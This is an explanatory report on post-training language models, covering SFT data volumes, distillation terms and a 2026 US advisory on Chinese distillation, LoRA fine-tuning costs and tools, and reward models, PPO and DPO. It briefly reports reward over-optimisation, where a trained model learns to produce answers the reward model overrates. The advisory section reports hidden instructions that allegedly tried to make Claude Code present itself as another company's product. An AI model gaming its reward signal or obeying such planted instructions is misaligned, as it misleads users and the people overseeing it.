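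The model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, rose from 27% to 50%. Training on all 59,000 examples took 394 GPU-hours and gave 53%, a difference of one problem. Training on a random 1,000 gave 37%, so the selection seems to have mattered, though the difference is only four problems on a small test. Making the selection also required building the full pool of 59,000 first.

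Alibaba had already trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on more than a million SFT examples, followed by preference training and reinforcement learning, and the model's pretraining data included a great deal of mathematics. The 1,000 examples built on this training by teaching an already capable model to reason at greater length before answering.

Developers who want a model to do many things well still use far more data. Lambert gives about a million prompts as a rule of thumb for SFT, close to the 939,344 in Tülu 3's mixture. The average score kept rising as the Tülu 3 team trained on larger portions of that mixture. Gains were especially clear in school mathematics, but truthfulness fell. Accuracy on mathematics, programming and science questions was still improving as OpenThoughts3 approached its full size of 1.2 million examples.

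A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on its 800,000 examples scored 73% on AIME 2024, while s1 scored 57% even when the researchers extended its reasoning. The two projects used different teachers and different versions of Qwen2.5, so the gap can't all be due to the number of examples. But it is large enough to cast doubt on the claim that 1,000 examples suffice for reasoning.

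Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx helped reconcile these results in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024). They trained models from several families on increasing numbers of examples and measured style and correctness separately. The models learned the style of an answer from a small number of examples, but their accuracy in mathematics and multi-step questions kept improving with more. Some of the researchers work for Scale AI, which sells training data, but the Tülu 3 and OpenThoughts results support the same conclusion.

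LIMA's judges mostly rated helpfulness and presentation, which a model learns quickly. The large collections are meant to teach correct answers across dozens of skills, and each skill needs its own examples. For a fine-tuner who wants a consistent tone or format, 1,000 good examples are a sensible start, and writing them by hand would cost only $22,500 at the generalist's price. Someone who wants a small model to get much better at mathematics will probably need hundreds of thousands of examples, which in practice have to come from distillation.

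Model size probably explains part of the disagreement too. LIMA had 65 billion parameters and s1 had 32 billion, while the main OpenThoughts3 model had 7 billion. Lambert says that bigger models mostly need less SFT data, and that much of it doesn't help them. They have usually learned more from each token of pretraining, so an example is more likely to bring out a skill they already have than to teach a new one. Using fewer examples doesn't necessarily save compute, though. A 405-billion-parameter model takes about fifty times as many operations per token as an 8-billion one, so training it on a tenth of the data would still take five times as much compute.

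The number of SFT examples has also become harder to interpret. Developers now put many question-and-answer texts and worked solutions into the last part of pretraining, often called midtraining, and Lambert calls midtraining and SFT almost indistinguishable in some respects. A model that needs only a few thousand SFT examples may have been trained on millions of very similar texts during midtraining.

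### What developers allow

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all restrict using their closed models' answers to develop competing models. None of them bans all training on answers, and the meaning of "competing" is open to interpretation. A program that sorts a company's own invoices probably doesn't compete with ChatGPT, but a general assistant probably does. The terms are a contract with the customer who requested the answers. It is much less clear whether they bind someone else who later downloads those answers as a published training set.

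Academic researchers mostly stopped worrying about using the outputs of closed models some time ago. At the start of 2025, Interconnects described research on these outputs as common practice, and distillation from strong models as a fundamental part of successful post-training. A company that sells its model has more to lose, as Databricks recognised with Dolly.

Using open-weight models is a simpler way to stay within the rules. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences do not restrict training on a model's answers, and DeepSeek explicitly invited people to distil R1. Meta's early Llama licences banned using outputs to improve other language models. The Llama 3.1 licence allows it, but the name of any model trained on Llama's answers or fine-tuned from Llama must begin with "Llama". These permissions help explain why Ai2 took most of Olmo 3's SFT answers from Qwen and DeepSeek models.

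### The accusation against six Chinese companies

In September 2026, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies of breaking American developers' terms: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), accepts that distillation is a legitimate technique but alleges that the companies hid who they were while taking billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models in millions of exchanges.

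NSA, CISA and FBI describe a grey market of "transfer stations", intermediaries that get around regional restrictions by passing requests to American models. Developers also shared premium subscriptions to save money, and their software switched to another route when a provider blocked one. The agencies say that Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3, and that MiniMax used hidden instructions to try to make Anthropic's Claude Code treat itself as a MiniMax product. They call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and say the Chinese government probably knew about it.

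The advisory says DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but at least eight of the twelve didn't exist when DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. The agencies may mean later versions, since DeepSeek kept updating both. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, which is hard to call mid-2025. The list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to use under Apache 2.0. These errors or loose descriptions don't disprove the main accusation, but they make the details less reliable.

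Billions of tokens is a lot of data for post-training, though very little for pretraining, which uses trillions. A million examples of 2,000 tokens each contain 2 billion tokens, and at $5 per million tokens they would cost $10,000. The amount in the advisory could therefore plausibly be enough for several large SFT sets. Those tokens could have saved the companies a lot of human labour and experimentation, but they would still have had to pretrain their own base models.

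DeepSeek had denied a similar charge before. Its researchers told reviewers of the R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the base model's web data could include text written by those models.

Mercor plans to open an office in Asia and hopes to sell human-written data to Chinese developers as well, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

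The countermeasures could affect small groups elsewhere. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise American companies to watch for new accounts that immediately use as much as they can, and to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. A university group that opens an account and requests 50,000 answers in a day could look suspicious, and might not notice that the answers had got worse. Groups that use only Qwen or DeepSeek answers avoid that risk. If the agencies are right, though, those groups' models and Olmo 3 are still learning indirectly from Claude and GPT.

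## Supervised fine-tuning on a small budget

A hobbyist with a base model and some examples can train the model using free software and a handful of settings. *Let's Go Through Post-Training Step-By-Step* (Hersch, 2026) describes a typical first run, in which Hersch trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a base model with half a billion parameters, on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. Before training, the question "How are you made? Who made you?" produced only more questions, about the user's name, age, religion and political philosophy. After one pass over the data, the model answered questions, though it often repeated itself.

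### Turning conversations into training text

A language model reads a single sequence of tokens, so the training program converts each conversation into one using a set of formatting rules called a chat template. Qwen's template opens each turn with a marker and the name of the speaker (system, user or assistant) and closes it with another marker. The system turn contains instructions that apply throughout the conversation. By default, these identify the model as Qwen and a helpful assistant.

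A base model has not learned what these turns are for. When Hersch sent requests to the base model through the template, it usually began its reply with the line about being a helpful assistant. SFT teaches the model to write only the assistant's turn.

The marker that closes a turn is easy to overlook. The model learns to stop by predicting it, and the software that runs the model must recognise it as the end of the answer. Some Qwen base models already contain a chat template, but *SFT Trainer*, Hugging Face's manual for a widely used training tool, warns that the user must still set the matching end token or answers may not stop properly.

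The program then measures how well the model predicts each answer:

loss = −(1/n) × Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens)

Here n is the number of answer tokens, p is the probability the model gives to the correct token, and log is the natural logarithm. A correct token given a probability of 50% adds 0.69 to the sum, and one given 90% adds 0.11. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the average.

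The model also processes the user's request, because the answer depends on it, but training normally counts only the model's errors in predicting the answer. Otherwise, part of the training would teach the model to imitate users. Unsloth's *LoRA fine-tuning Hyperparameters Guide* reports that training on answers alone raises accuracy by about 1%, and by more for long conversations.

TRL, Hugging Face's training library, computes the loss only on the answer by default if each example has separate fields for the request and the answer. If each example is a list of messages, the user has to switch this on, and this doesn't always work. A forum thread, *SFTTrainerflags blocks assistant_only_loss=True*, reports that TRL rejected the setting for Qwen3.5-4B-Base because the model can also read images, although the user was training it only on text. Another thread, *Automatic -100 masking of the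 questions in Labels*, recommends inspecting one real batch before training. This takes a few minutes and shows which tokens count towards the loss and any mistakes in the template.

### Learning rate, batches and passes

The learning rate sets how much each training step changes the model's weights. Too high a rate makes training unstable, and too low a rate barely changes the model. Unsloth recommends starting at 0.0002 when training a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, and using a lower rate when training the whole model. The training program usually raises the rate gradually over the first 5% to 10% of the steps and then lowers it.

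Unsloth suggests a batch of 16 examples for each training step. A small graphics card may have room for only two at a time, so the program can process eight groups of two in turn and add up the results before it changes any parameters. This gives the same update with less memory. Hersch also used batches of 16, processed as four groups of four, so one pass over Alpaca took 3,251 steps.

Unsloth recommends one to three passes over the data. More passes increasingly cause overfitting, where the model memorises the examples and does worse on new requests. Three is not a strict limit, since OpenAI trained InstructGPT for sixteen passes and human ratings kept improving, but OpenAI could pay people for those ratings.

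To detect overfitting, the hobbyist keeps some examples out of training and measures the loss on them. Unsloth's *Fine-tuning LLMs Guide* suggests holding out 20% of the data. That is sensible for a few hundred examples, but with 50,000, holding out one or two thousand should be enough. If the loss keeps falling on the training examples but starts rising on the held-out ones, further training is probably making the model worse.

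As a rough guide, Unsloth also says that a training loss of 0.5 to 1.0 is often a good sign and that a model with a loss below 0.2 is probably overfitting. At a loss of 0.2, the model typically gives the correct token a probability of 82%, compared with 61% at 0.5 and 37% at 1.0. But a model trained on predictable data, such as standard forms to fill in, could reach 0.2 without memorising anything, so the held-out loss is a better guide.

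Neither loss measures how good the answers are. A hobbyist should also write a few dozen new requests and compare the model's answers from before and after training.

### Fitting the model into memory

Memory usually limits a hobbyist more than computing speed. *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on training very large models, gives the standard count for Adam, the usual algorithm for updating parameters. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) breaks the same count down as follows, in bytes per parameter:

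- 2 for the parameter itself
- 2 for its gradient, which shows how the parameter should change
- 4 for a more precise copy of the parameter
- 8 for two running averages that Adam keeps of past gradients

Full fine-tuning takes a total of 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or about 128 gigabytes for an 8-billion-parameter model. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, and a high-end gaming card such as the RTX 4090 has 24.

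LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, avoids most of this. It keeps each original matrix of weights, W, fixed and trains two much smaller matrices, A and B:

W′ = W + BA

A 4096 × 4096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, A has 16 × 4096 weights and B has 4096 × 16, for a total of 131,072, or 0.8% of the original. A reduces the 4,096 numbers coming into the layer to 16, and B expands those 16 into 4,096 corrections to the layer's output. A higher rank allows more varied corrections. B starts as all zeros, so the model's behavior is unchanged when training begins. Most software also multiplies BA by α/r, where r is the rank and α is a number the user sets.

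Since W never changes, it needs no gradients or running averages. A rank-16 adapter on all the layers of Llama 3.1 8B has about 44 million weights, which take up 0.7 gigabytes at 16 bytes each, on top of the 16 gigabytes needed to load the model. QLoRA reduces the 16 gigabytes to 4 by storing the fixed model at 4 bits per parameter. Unsloth describes QLoRA as slightly slower and slightly less accurate than LoRA, but recommends it as a starting point because it runs on so many cards.

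| Method, 8 billion parameters | Model weights | Everything else for training | Total | With a 20% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 16 GB | 112 GB | 128 GB | 154 GB |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 16 GB | 0.7 GB | 16.7 GB | 20 GB |
| QLoRA, rank 16 | 4 GB | 0.7 GB | 4.7 GB | 5.6 GB |

The margin follows hamel.dev's *Estimating vRAM*, which adds 20% to a similar calculation. It has to cover the activations, the intermediate results the program keeps until it has computed the gradients. According to Sebastian Raschka, these grow with the number of examples processed at once, their length, and the width and depth of the model. With long documents, they can need far more than the 20% margin. The program can discard some activations and recalculate them later, which saves memory but takes more time.

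Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues at the University of Washington, who invented QLoRA, demonstrated it in May 2023 with Guanaco, a family of LLaMA models fine-tuned on OpenAssistant conversations. The largest, with 65 billion parameters, trained in about a day on one 48-gigabyte GPU, whereas full fine-tuning would have needed 1,040 gigabytes by the count above. GPT-4 judged Guanaco to be close to ChatGPT on 80 questions, though, as with LIMA, such a test mostly reflects helpfulness and presentation. Newer models soon overtook Guanaco, but QLoRA is still widely used.

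### Time and money for one run

Suppose a hobbyist trains an 8-billion-parameter model for three passes over 50,000 examples of 500 tokens each, or 75 million tokens in total. At 6 operations per parameter per token, full fine-tuning takes 3.6 × 10^18 operations, or 2.5 hours on an H100 at 40% of its peak speed. At the October 2026 price of $2.74 an hour, the run costs about $7.

LoRA needs about two-thirds as many operations as full fine-tuning. For each token, training a matrix of N × N weights takes N² multiplications to calculate the output, N² to pass the error back to the previous layer, and N² to work out how the weights should change. LoRA skips the weight-change calculation for the large matrix and instead does 6 × N × r multiplications for A and B. With N at 4,096 and r at 16, the total is 67.4% of the original. The run then takes 1.7 hours on the H100 and costs about $5. An RTX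 4090 has about a sixth of the H100's peak speed, so the same job would take roughly ten hours and could run overnight.

Huynh (2026), in *Tinker Model Pricing*, assumes that LoRA training on an A100, the H100's predecessor, processes 14 million tokens an hour and costs $1.30 an hour. At those rates, training on 75 million tokens takes 5.4 hours and costs $7. Huynh calls the speed conservative, but it corresponds to about 40% of the A100's peak, and a beginner's script may run slower.

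These estimates leave out several things that can easily double the cost:

- Recalculating activations to save memory takes up to 2 more operations per parameter per token, which can cancel LoRA's saving.
- Examples in a batch differ in length, and the program pads the shorter ones with empty tokens. Packing several short examples into one sequence avoids most of this waste.
- QLoRA has to convert the 4-bit weights back to a higher precision whenever it uses them.
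- A rented card costs money while it loads the model, generates test answers or waits for the user to fix a mistake.

The cost of repeating a run matters more than the cost of a single run. Testing five learning rates takes five runs, so a $7 job becomes a $35 one. Huynh cites a tutorial in which training Qwen3-8B for four passes over 7,244 examples used about $25 of credit on a hosted service, including failed attempts.

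Measured costs are also low. FinLoRA, a project on financial language models, reports in its *Resource Usage and Cost Analysis* that LoRA fine-tuning took 14.9 hours on four A5000 workstation cards and cost $15.50. QLoRA took 14.1 hours, so it is not always slower than LoRA. Fine-tuning one of Google's closed Gemini 2.0 models cost $162, and FinLoRA estimated $312 for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Customers who fine-tune these closed models also do not receive the weights.

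### When an adapter is as good as full fine-tuning

Earlier research disagreed about whether LoRA makes a model much worse than full fine-tuning does, partly because the two methods need different learning rates. For Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), Schulman and colleagues trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on the Tülu 3 and OpenThoughts3 data, with LoRA ranks from 1 to 512. They tried a range of learning rates for each setting and compared the best results.

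High-rank adapters and full fine-tuning learned at almost the same speed and reached almost the same loss. Adapters with lower ranks kept up at first, then fell behind once they had too few weights for the amount of data. Schulman and colleagues suggest estimating this limit by comparing how much a model can store, which earlier work found to be about 2 bits per parameter, with the roughly 1 bit per token needed to memorise typical training text.

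By this estimate, the 50,000 examples above contain 25 million bits, since repeated passes add nothing new, and a rank-16 adapter on Llama 3.1 8B can store about 88 million. If Tülu 3's 939,344 examples also average 500 tokens, they contain about 470 million bits, which is too much for a rank-16 adapter but within the 1.4 billion bits that a rank-256 adapter can store. A million reasoning examples of 10,000 tokens would contain 10 billion bits and exceed both. A model can learn from an example without memorising every word, so an adapter will probably cope with more data than this suggests, but the estimate helps explain why hobbyists can rely on adapters while labs with very large data sets often train every weight.

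Adapters also have to cover the whole model. Early users often added them only to the attention matrices. Schulman and colleagues found that this worked clearly worse than adding them to the MLP layers, which process each token separately and hold most of the parameters, even when both adapters had about 250 million weights. In some tests with large batches, adapters also did worse than full fine-tuning, and raising the rank did not help. Both methods gave their best results with small batches, though.

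The best learning rate for LoRA was consistently about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning (the fitted ratio across 14 models was 9.8), and it may be closer to 15 times for very short runs. Someone who adds LoRA to a full fine-tuning run without changing the settings will therefore use a learning rate that is far too low, and may conclude that LoRA doesn't work. Schulman and colleagues have no satisfactory explanation for the ratio.

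Thinking Machines sells Tinker, a fine-tuning service that offers only LoRA, so it has an interest in the result. Its SFT experiments measured loss rather than the quality of the answers. Baseten (2025), which sells computing for AI models, tested the claim on a practical task, writing up medical consultations. Adapters of rank 8 and above matched full fine-tuning with up to 30,000 examples, while ranks 1 and 4 began to fall behind at that size. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to repeating the experiments, reports a successful reproduction with its 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3. That run used reinforcement learning, for which even rank 1 is often enough, so it is weak evidence about SFT.

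*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (October 2026) compared full fine-tuning with LoRA on a small model that classified prompts as safe or unsafe. Full fine-tuning scored 84.6% and LoRA 82.6%, averaged over 15 runs each. But the researchers fixed both learning rates in advance, and both were four times too high, which lowered LoRA's validation score by 3.4 points and full fine-tuning's by only 0.2. The choice of learning rate could therefore account for the whole gap, so the result may not contradict Thinking Machines. The best rates were 0.00005 for LoRA and 0.000005 for full fine-tuning, again a ratio of ten. LoRA may be just as good when well tuned, but in this test it was much more sensitive to a bad learning rate.

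Researchers have also proposed many variants intended to improve on LoRA. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) examined 64 studies of these variants and found that fewer than 30% had tuned the learning rate. They tested plain LoRA against nine variants on models from 0.6 to 13 billion parameters, tuning each method. The best results were all within 1% to 2% of one another. On mathematics with Qwen3-0.6B, only 0.84 points separated the best method from the worst. A hobbyist will therefore usually gain more from trying three learning rates with plain LoRA than from trying three variants at the same rate.

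Changing the rank can also require a new learning rate. Schulman and colleagues kept α at 32 and found that the best learning rate varied by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512. Unsloth recommends setting α to the rank or twice the rank, so α grows with the rank. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) shows that how the best learning rate varies with rank depends on choices such as how α is set. Rank 16 with an α of 32 is a convenient starting point because it fits both approaches.

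### Tools and rented services

The main tools for training on one's own or rented hardware are free and differ mostly in how much code the user has to write. Hosted services also manage the hardware, but cost more per token. The prices below are for training an 8-billion-parameter model with LoRA on the same 75 million tokens.

| Tool or service | What it takes care of | What the user still does | Cost of the run |
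|---|---|---|---|
| TRL | Templates, loss, batches, packing | Write a short Python script and find a GPU | About $5 to rent an H100 |
| Axolotl, LLaMA-Factory | The same, from a settings file or a single command | Choose the settings and find a GPU | About $5 |
| Unsloth | Faster, memory-saving code, ready-made notebooks and compressed models | Adapt a notebook; find a GPU for larger jobs | About $5 or less |
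| Tinker | GPUs, scheduling and saved copies of the adapter | Prepare the data and write the training loop | $33 |

Unsloth is the easiest tool for a beginner. Its notebooks run on free online services such as Google Colab, its smallest jobs need only 3 gigabytes of graphics memory, and it now has a web interface that requires no programming. According to Hugging Face's manual, Unsloth can train up to twice as fast with up to 70% less memory. Unsloth works with TRL, so TRL users can get the same benefits. Hersch used LLaMA-Factory, which comes with a Qwen template and, once the user selects it, automatically excludes the requests from the loss.

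With Tinker, the user writes a program on an ordinary computer that sends instructions such as "process this batch" or "generate an answer", and Thinking Machines runs them on its own cluster. Users can switch models by changing one line of code, according to InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025). Because each customer trains an adapter, many customers can share one copy of the original model.

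Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* listed training on Qwen3-8B at $0.44 per million tokens in October 2026. The newer Qwen3.5-9B cost $1.463, or $110 for the same run. In May, the *Models & Pricing* page of Prime Intellect, which mainly offers reinforcement learning, listed Qwen3.5-9B at $0.60, or $45 for the run. Comparing both models and providers before starting can therefore save money.

For a small model, renting a GPU directly is cheaper than using Tinker if the user can keep the GPU busy. Huynh, whose employer rents out GPUs, puts the break-even point at 40% to 50% utilisation, but his own figures imply a much lower one. An A100 at $1.30 an hour processes a million tokens for about 9 cents, a fifth of Tinker's price, so it is cheaper if it spends more than about a fifth of its time training. Someone who runs short experiments and spends hours looking at the results in between could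 easily fall below that.

Tinker is most useful for models too large for any hobbyist to load. Kimi-K3.1-Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, and at 2 bytes each, its weights alone would fill the memory of seventy H100s. Tinker charges $32 per million training tokens for it, or $2,400 for the whole run of 75 million tokens.

The main risk of a hosted service is that the provider can drop a model. In June 2026 Thinking Machines removed all the Llama models and many of the Qwen models from Tinker. Customers can download their adapters and run them elsewhere, but they can't repeat or extend the training on Tinker after the model is removed.

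### When a run goes wrong

Many failed runs finish without an error message, so the user has to recognise the problem from the loss or the answers.

| Sign | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't stop, or goes on to write the user's next message | The training text lacks the end marker, or the software expects a different one | Check the last tokens of a processed example |
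| Good answers during testing, poor ones in another program | The other program uses a different chat template | Use the same template in both |
| Training loss falls while held-out loss rises | Overfitting | Make fewer passes, lower the learning rate or add data |
| Loss jumps about | Learning rate too high | Try a third of the rate |
| Loss barely moves | Learning rate too low, or the program is ignoring the answers | Inspect one batch, then raise the rate |
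| The program runs out of memory | Too many examples at once, or very long ones | Process one or two at a time and add up the results |

The program can also remove the end marker when it cuts long examples to a maximum length. If it cuts off the end of most answers, the model learns that answers break off in the middle. Unsloth's beginner guide suggests a limit of 2,048 tokens for testing, which is too short for many reasoning examples.

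An overfitted adapter is sometimes still usable. Unsloth suggests halving α after training, which halves the adapter's effect and gives a model midway between the original and the fine-tuned one. This takes seconds, so it is worth trying before retraining. Apart from overfitting, training can also weaken skills and safeguards that the new examples don't cover.

Repetition is harder to diagnose because it has several causes. When Hersch asked the fine-tuned model to explain machine learning to a ten-year-old, it gave a dry definition and then repeated itself for several paragraphs. A model always continues from a good answer during SFT but from its own text in use, and once it has repeated a sentence, another repetition becomes more likely. Small models are particularly prone to this, and Hersch's had only half a billion parameters. The adapter was also weak by Thinking Machines' standards,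 with rank 8 on just two of the attention matrices.

Giving the original model the same request can help identify why a fine-tuned model loops. If the original loops too, a larger model will probably help more than better settings. If only the fine-tuned model loops, the most likely causes are the end marker, the number of training passes and repetitive training answers. Most text-generation software can penalise repeated words, which often hides the problem but can damage answers that need repetition, such as code. Hersch's model gave shorter answers and looped less after preference training, though it still sometimes repeated that OpenAI had developed it.

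## Training on preferences

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model only on good answers, so it doesn't directly penalize habits such as repetition or padding. Preference training also uses worse answers for comparison, so it can make those habits less likely.

### Reward models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, is the classic form of preference training. It uses a reward model trained on people's choices between answers. The reward model usually starts as a copy of the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model, with an extra layer that turns its output into a single score.

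The Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952, converts scores into the probability that a person will prefer answer A to answer B:

p(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

OpenAI's loss for its reward model was the negative logarithm of this probability. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 5 and 3 give the same probability as scores of 2 and 0. A score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score of another answer to the same request. The formula also assumes that everyone judges answers on the same scale. If half the judges like short answers and half like long ones, the reward model learns that length makes no difference, which suits neither group.

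The reinforcement learning step then adjusts the language model to maximise

average reward − β × drift

Drift is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the answers the model writes, where π is the probability the model now gives an answer and π_ref is the probability the reference model gives it. The reference model is an unchanged copy of the SFT model. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. The penalty keeps the model away from odd answers that the reward model overrates, and it also preserves variety. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that without the penalty, the model may settle on a single high-scoring answer.

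This stage needs a lot of memory because PPO, the algorithm OpenAI used, normally works with four models: the one in training, the reference model, the reward model and a value model. The value model predicts the final score of a partly written answer, which helps the algorithm work out which tokens raised or lowered the score. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the reward model guides the training of both the language model and the value model, so a poor reward model can do a lot of harm.

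If all four models have 8 billion parameters, the two being trained take 128 gigabytes each and the two fixed ones take 16 gigabytes each. The total is 288 gigabytes, not counting activations, which requires at least four H100s, compared with two for full SFT. Developers can save memory by using a smaller reward model, as OpenAI did for the largest InstructGPT.

Even a good reward model only approximates human judgement, and with enough training the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores too highly. The usual sign of this over-optimisation is that the reward keeps rising while people's ratings or test results stall and then fall. Answers may become longer, fill up with headings and bullet points, or start to resemble one another. Developers can stop training earlier, raise β, or collect new comparisons of the answers the model now writes.

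### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. It starts from the same objective, average reward minus β times drift, and takes three steps.

First, for any given reward, the objective has an exact solution. Writing x for the request and y for the answer, the best possible model is

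π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The formula for π\* multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the reward, then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this formula into the objective gives β log Z(x) minus β times the model's drift from π\*. The first term doesn't depend on the model, and the drift is smallest when the model equals π\*, so π\* is the best model.

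The formula is also sensitive to β. If one answer scores a point higher than another, its odds against the other rise by a factor of 2.7 when β is 1, and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1. Nobody can use the formula directly, because calculating Z(x) means adding up a term for every answer the model could write.

The second step is to take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x,y) = β log(π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

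Third, this expression goes into the Bradley-Terry formula, which needs only the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same request, so β log Z(x) is the same for both and cancels out. Replacing π\* with the model in training, π, gives the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected))])

Everything in it is easy to calculate from the probabilities that two language models give to text that already exists.

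Suppose β is 0.1 and training has raised the chosen answer's log-ratio to 2, so the model gives that answer 7.4 times the probability the reference model does. The rejected answer's log-ratio has fallen to −1, so its probability is 0.37 times that under the reference model. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3, and the loss is −ln σ(0.3) = −ln 0.574 ≈ 0.55. At the start of training, the two models are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.69.

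Each update makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. The update's strength is proportional to σ(−margin), which is 0.5 at the start and 0.43 for this pair, so a pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin has little further effect. Rafailov and colleagues report that a simpler version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

The loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios. Values of −5 and −8 also give a margin of 0.3, even though the chosen answer has become far less likely. A DPO run can therefore have a falling loss while both answers become less likely, which is a good reason to track the two log-ratios separately. Long answers can also dominate because their log-ratios add up over more tokens, so many developers now divide each log-ratio by the length of the answer.

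DPO needs only the model in training and the reference model in memory, which together take 144 gigabytes for full training with 8 billion parameters. Training a LoRA adapter takes even less memory, because the same model serves as the reference when the adapter is switched off. Each token requires 6 operations per parameter for the model in training and 2 for the reference. At that rate, one pass over 50,000 pairs of 500-token answers takes about 2.2 hours on an H100 and costs about $6, roughly the same as the SFT run of similar size.

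In the original experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or outperformed PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and answering single requests. Yet for months nobody used it to train a widely noticed model. According to Lambert's post *Tülu 3*, the breakthrough came in late 2023, when the developers of Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 found that DPO needed a lower learning rate.

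### Who makes the comparisons

Meta collected more than a million human comparisons for Llama 2 in 2023. At 2025 prices of $5 to $20 per judgement, that many would cost at least $5 million to $20 million. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, then used them over several rounds to select the highest-scoring answers for further training and to run PPO.

Meta ran six rounds of collection and training for Llama 3 in 2024. In each round, according to Interconnects, it trained a reward model, used it to pick the best of several answers to each prompt, ran SFT on those answers and finished with DPO. The best models from each round were the starting point for the next. Meta had dropped reinforcement learning but kept the reward model, using it only to filter answers. Repeating the process also kept the comparisons up to date, since judgements about an old model's answers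 are less informative about a better model's mistakes.

Small groups could not afford this. Lambert puts the necessary data budget at $100,000 to $1 million, and many open developers argued at the time that SFT was enough. UltraFeedback gave small groups a cheaper option. It had several models answer each prompt and GPT-4 score the answers, which produced about 60,000 comparisons. Hugging Face used them to train Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model. According to Lambert, UltraFeedback was arguably still the best open preference data a year later.

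Ai2 extended the approach for Tülu 3 in 2024, using 271,000 prompts and GPT-4o as the judge. It also included answers from the model it was training, so that some of the comparisons covered that model's own mistakes. The judging cost about $10,000, or roughly 4 cents a prompt.

| Preference data | Who or what judges | Size | Cost of judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | People | Over 1 million comparisons | $5 million to $20 million or more, at 2025 prices |
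| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | About 60,000 comparisons | $2,200, at Tülu 3's cost per prompt |
| Tülu 3 | GPT-4o | 271,000 prompts | About $10,000 |
| Olmo 3 Think | Nobody | 200,000 prompts | Nothing |

The model judges tend to be biased towards long answers and elaborate formatting, and a model trained on their choices learns to produce both.

### Pairs from a stronger and a weaker model

Ai2 didn't need a judge for Olmo 3 because it took the chosen answers from one model and the rejected answers from a much weaker one. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) had shown in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that such pairs can improve a model even when both answers are worse than what it already writes. The model learns from the difference, or delta, between the two answers.

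They first demonstrated this with bold headings, which are easy to count. Llama 3.2 3B normally put about six in an answer. SFT on answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4, as expected. But after DPO on pairs in which the chosen answer had three headings and the rejected one had two, the model wrote 81 per answer, turning nearly every word into a heading. It had learned to add headings, and went far beyond the number in either example. This is also a case of over-optimisation, though no reward model was involved.

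In a realistic test, Geng and colleagues trained the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B on new preference data, in which Qwen2.5 3B wrote all the chosen answers and Qwen2.5 1.5B all the rejected ones. The model's average score on eleven tests rose from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original Tülu 3 data, even though the 3B model was about as good as the model being trained. GPT-4o preferred the 3B model's answer in 80.5% of the pairs.

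Using the small models also cut the compute for generating answers to about 6% of the original. If both models write 500 tokens for each of the 271,000 prompts, and generation runs at a tenth of the speed of a well-run training job, generating all the answers would take about 8.5 H100-hours, or $23. The main saving comes from not spending $10,000 on GPT-4o.

SFT on the chosen answers alone often makes the model worse. The table gives average test scores from two of Geng and colleagues' experiments with weak answers and from *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). The tests differ between rows, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

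| Model | Before | After SFT on the chosen answers | After DPO on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B, development version | 70.3 | 64.5 | 72.9 |

Geng and colleagues proved a similar result for logistic regression, a much simpler model. One can picture each model as an arrow, with a perfect model pointing due north. Two weak teachers may both point mostly sideways, but if one points slightly further north, subtracting the other from it leaves an arrow with a northward part and a sideways part. The sideways part comes from the teachers' errors. When the models have very many parameters, these errors are unlikely to line up with the student's own, so the student improves at first. If training goes on too long, the student begins to learn the errors too.

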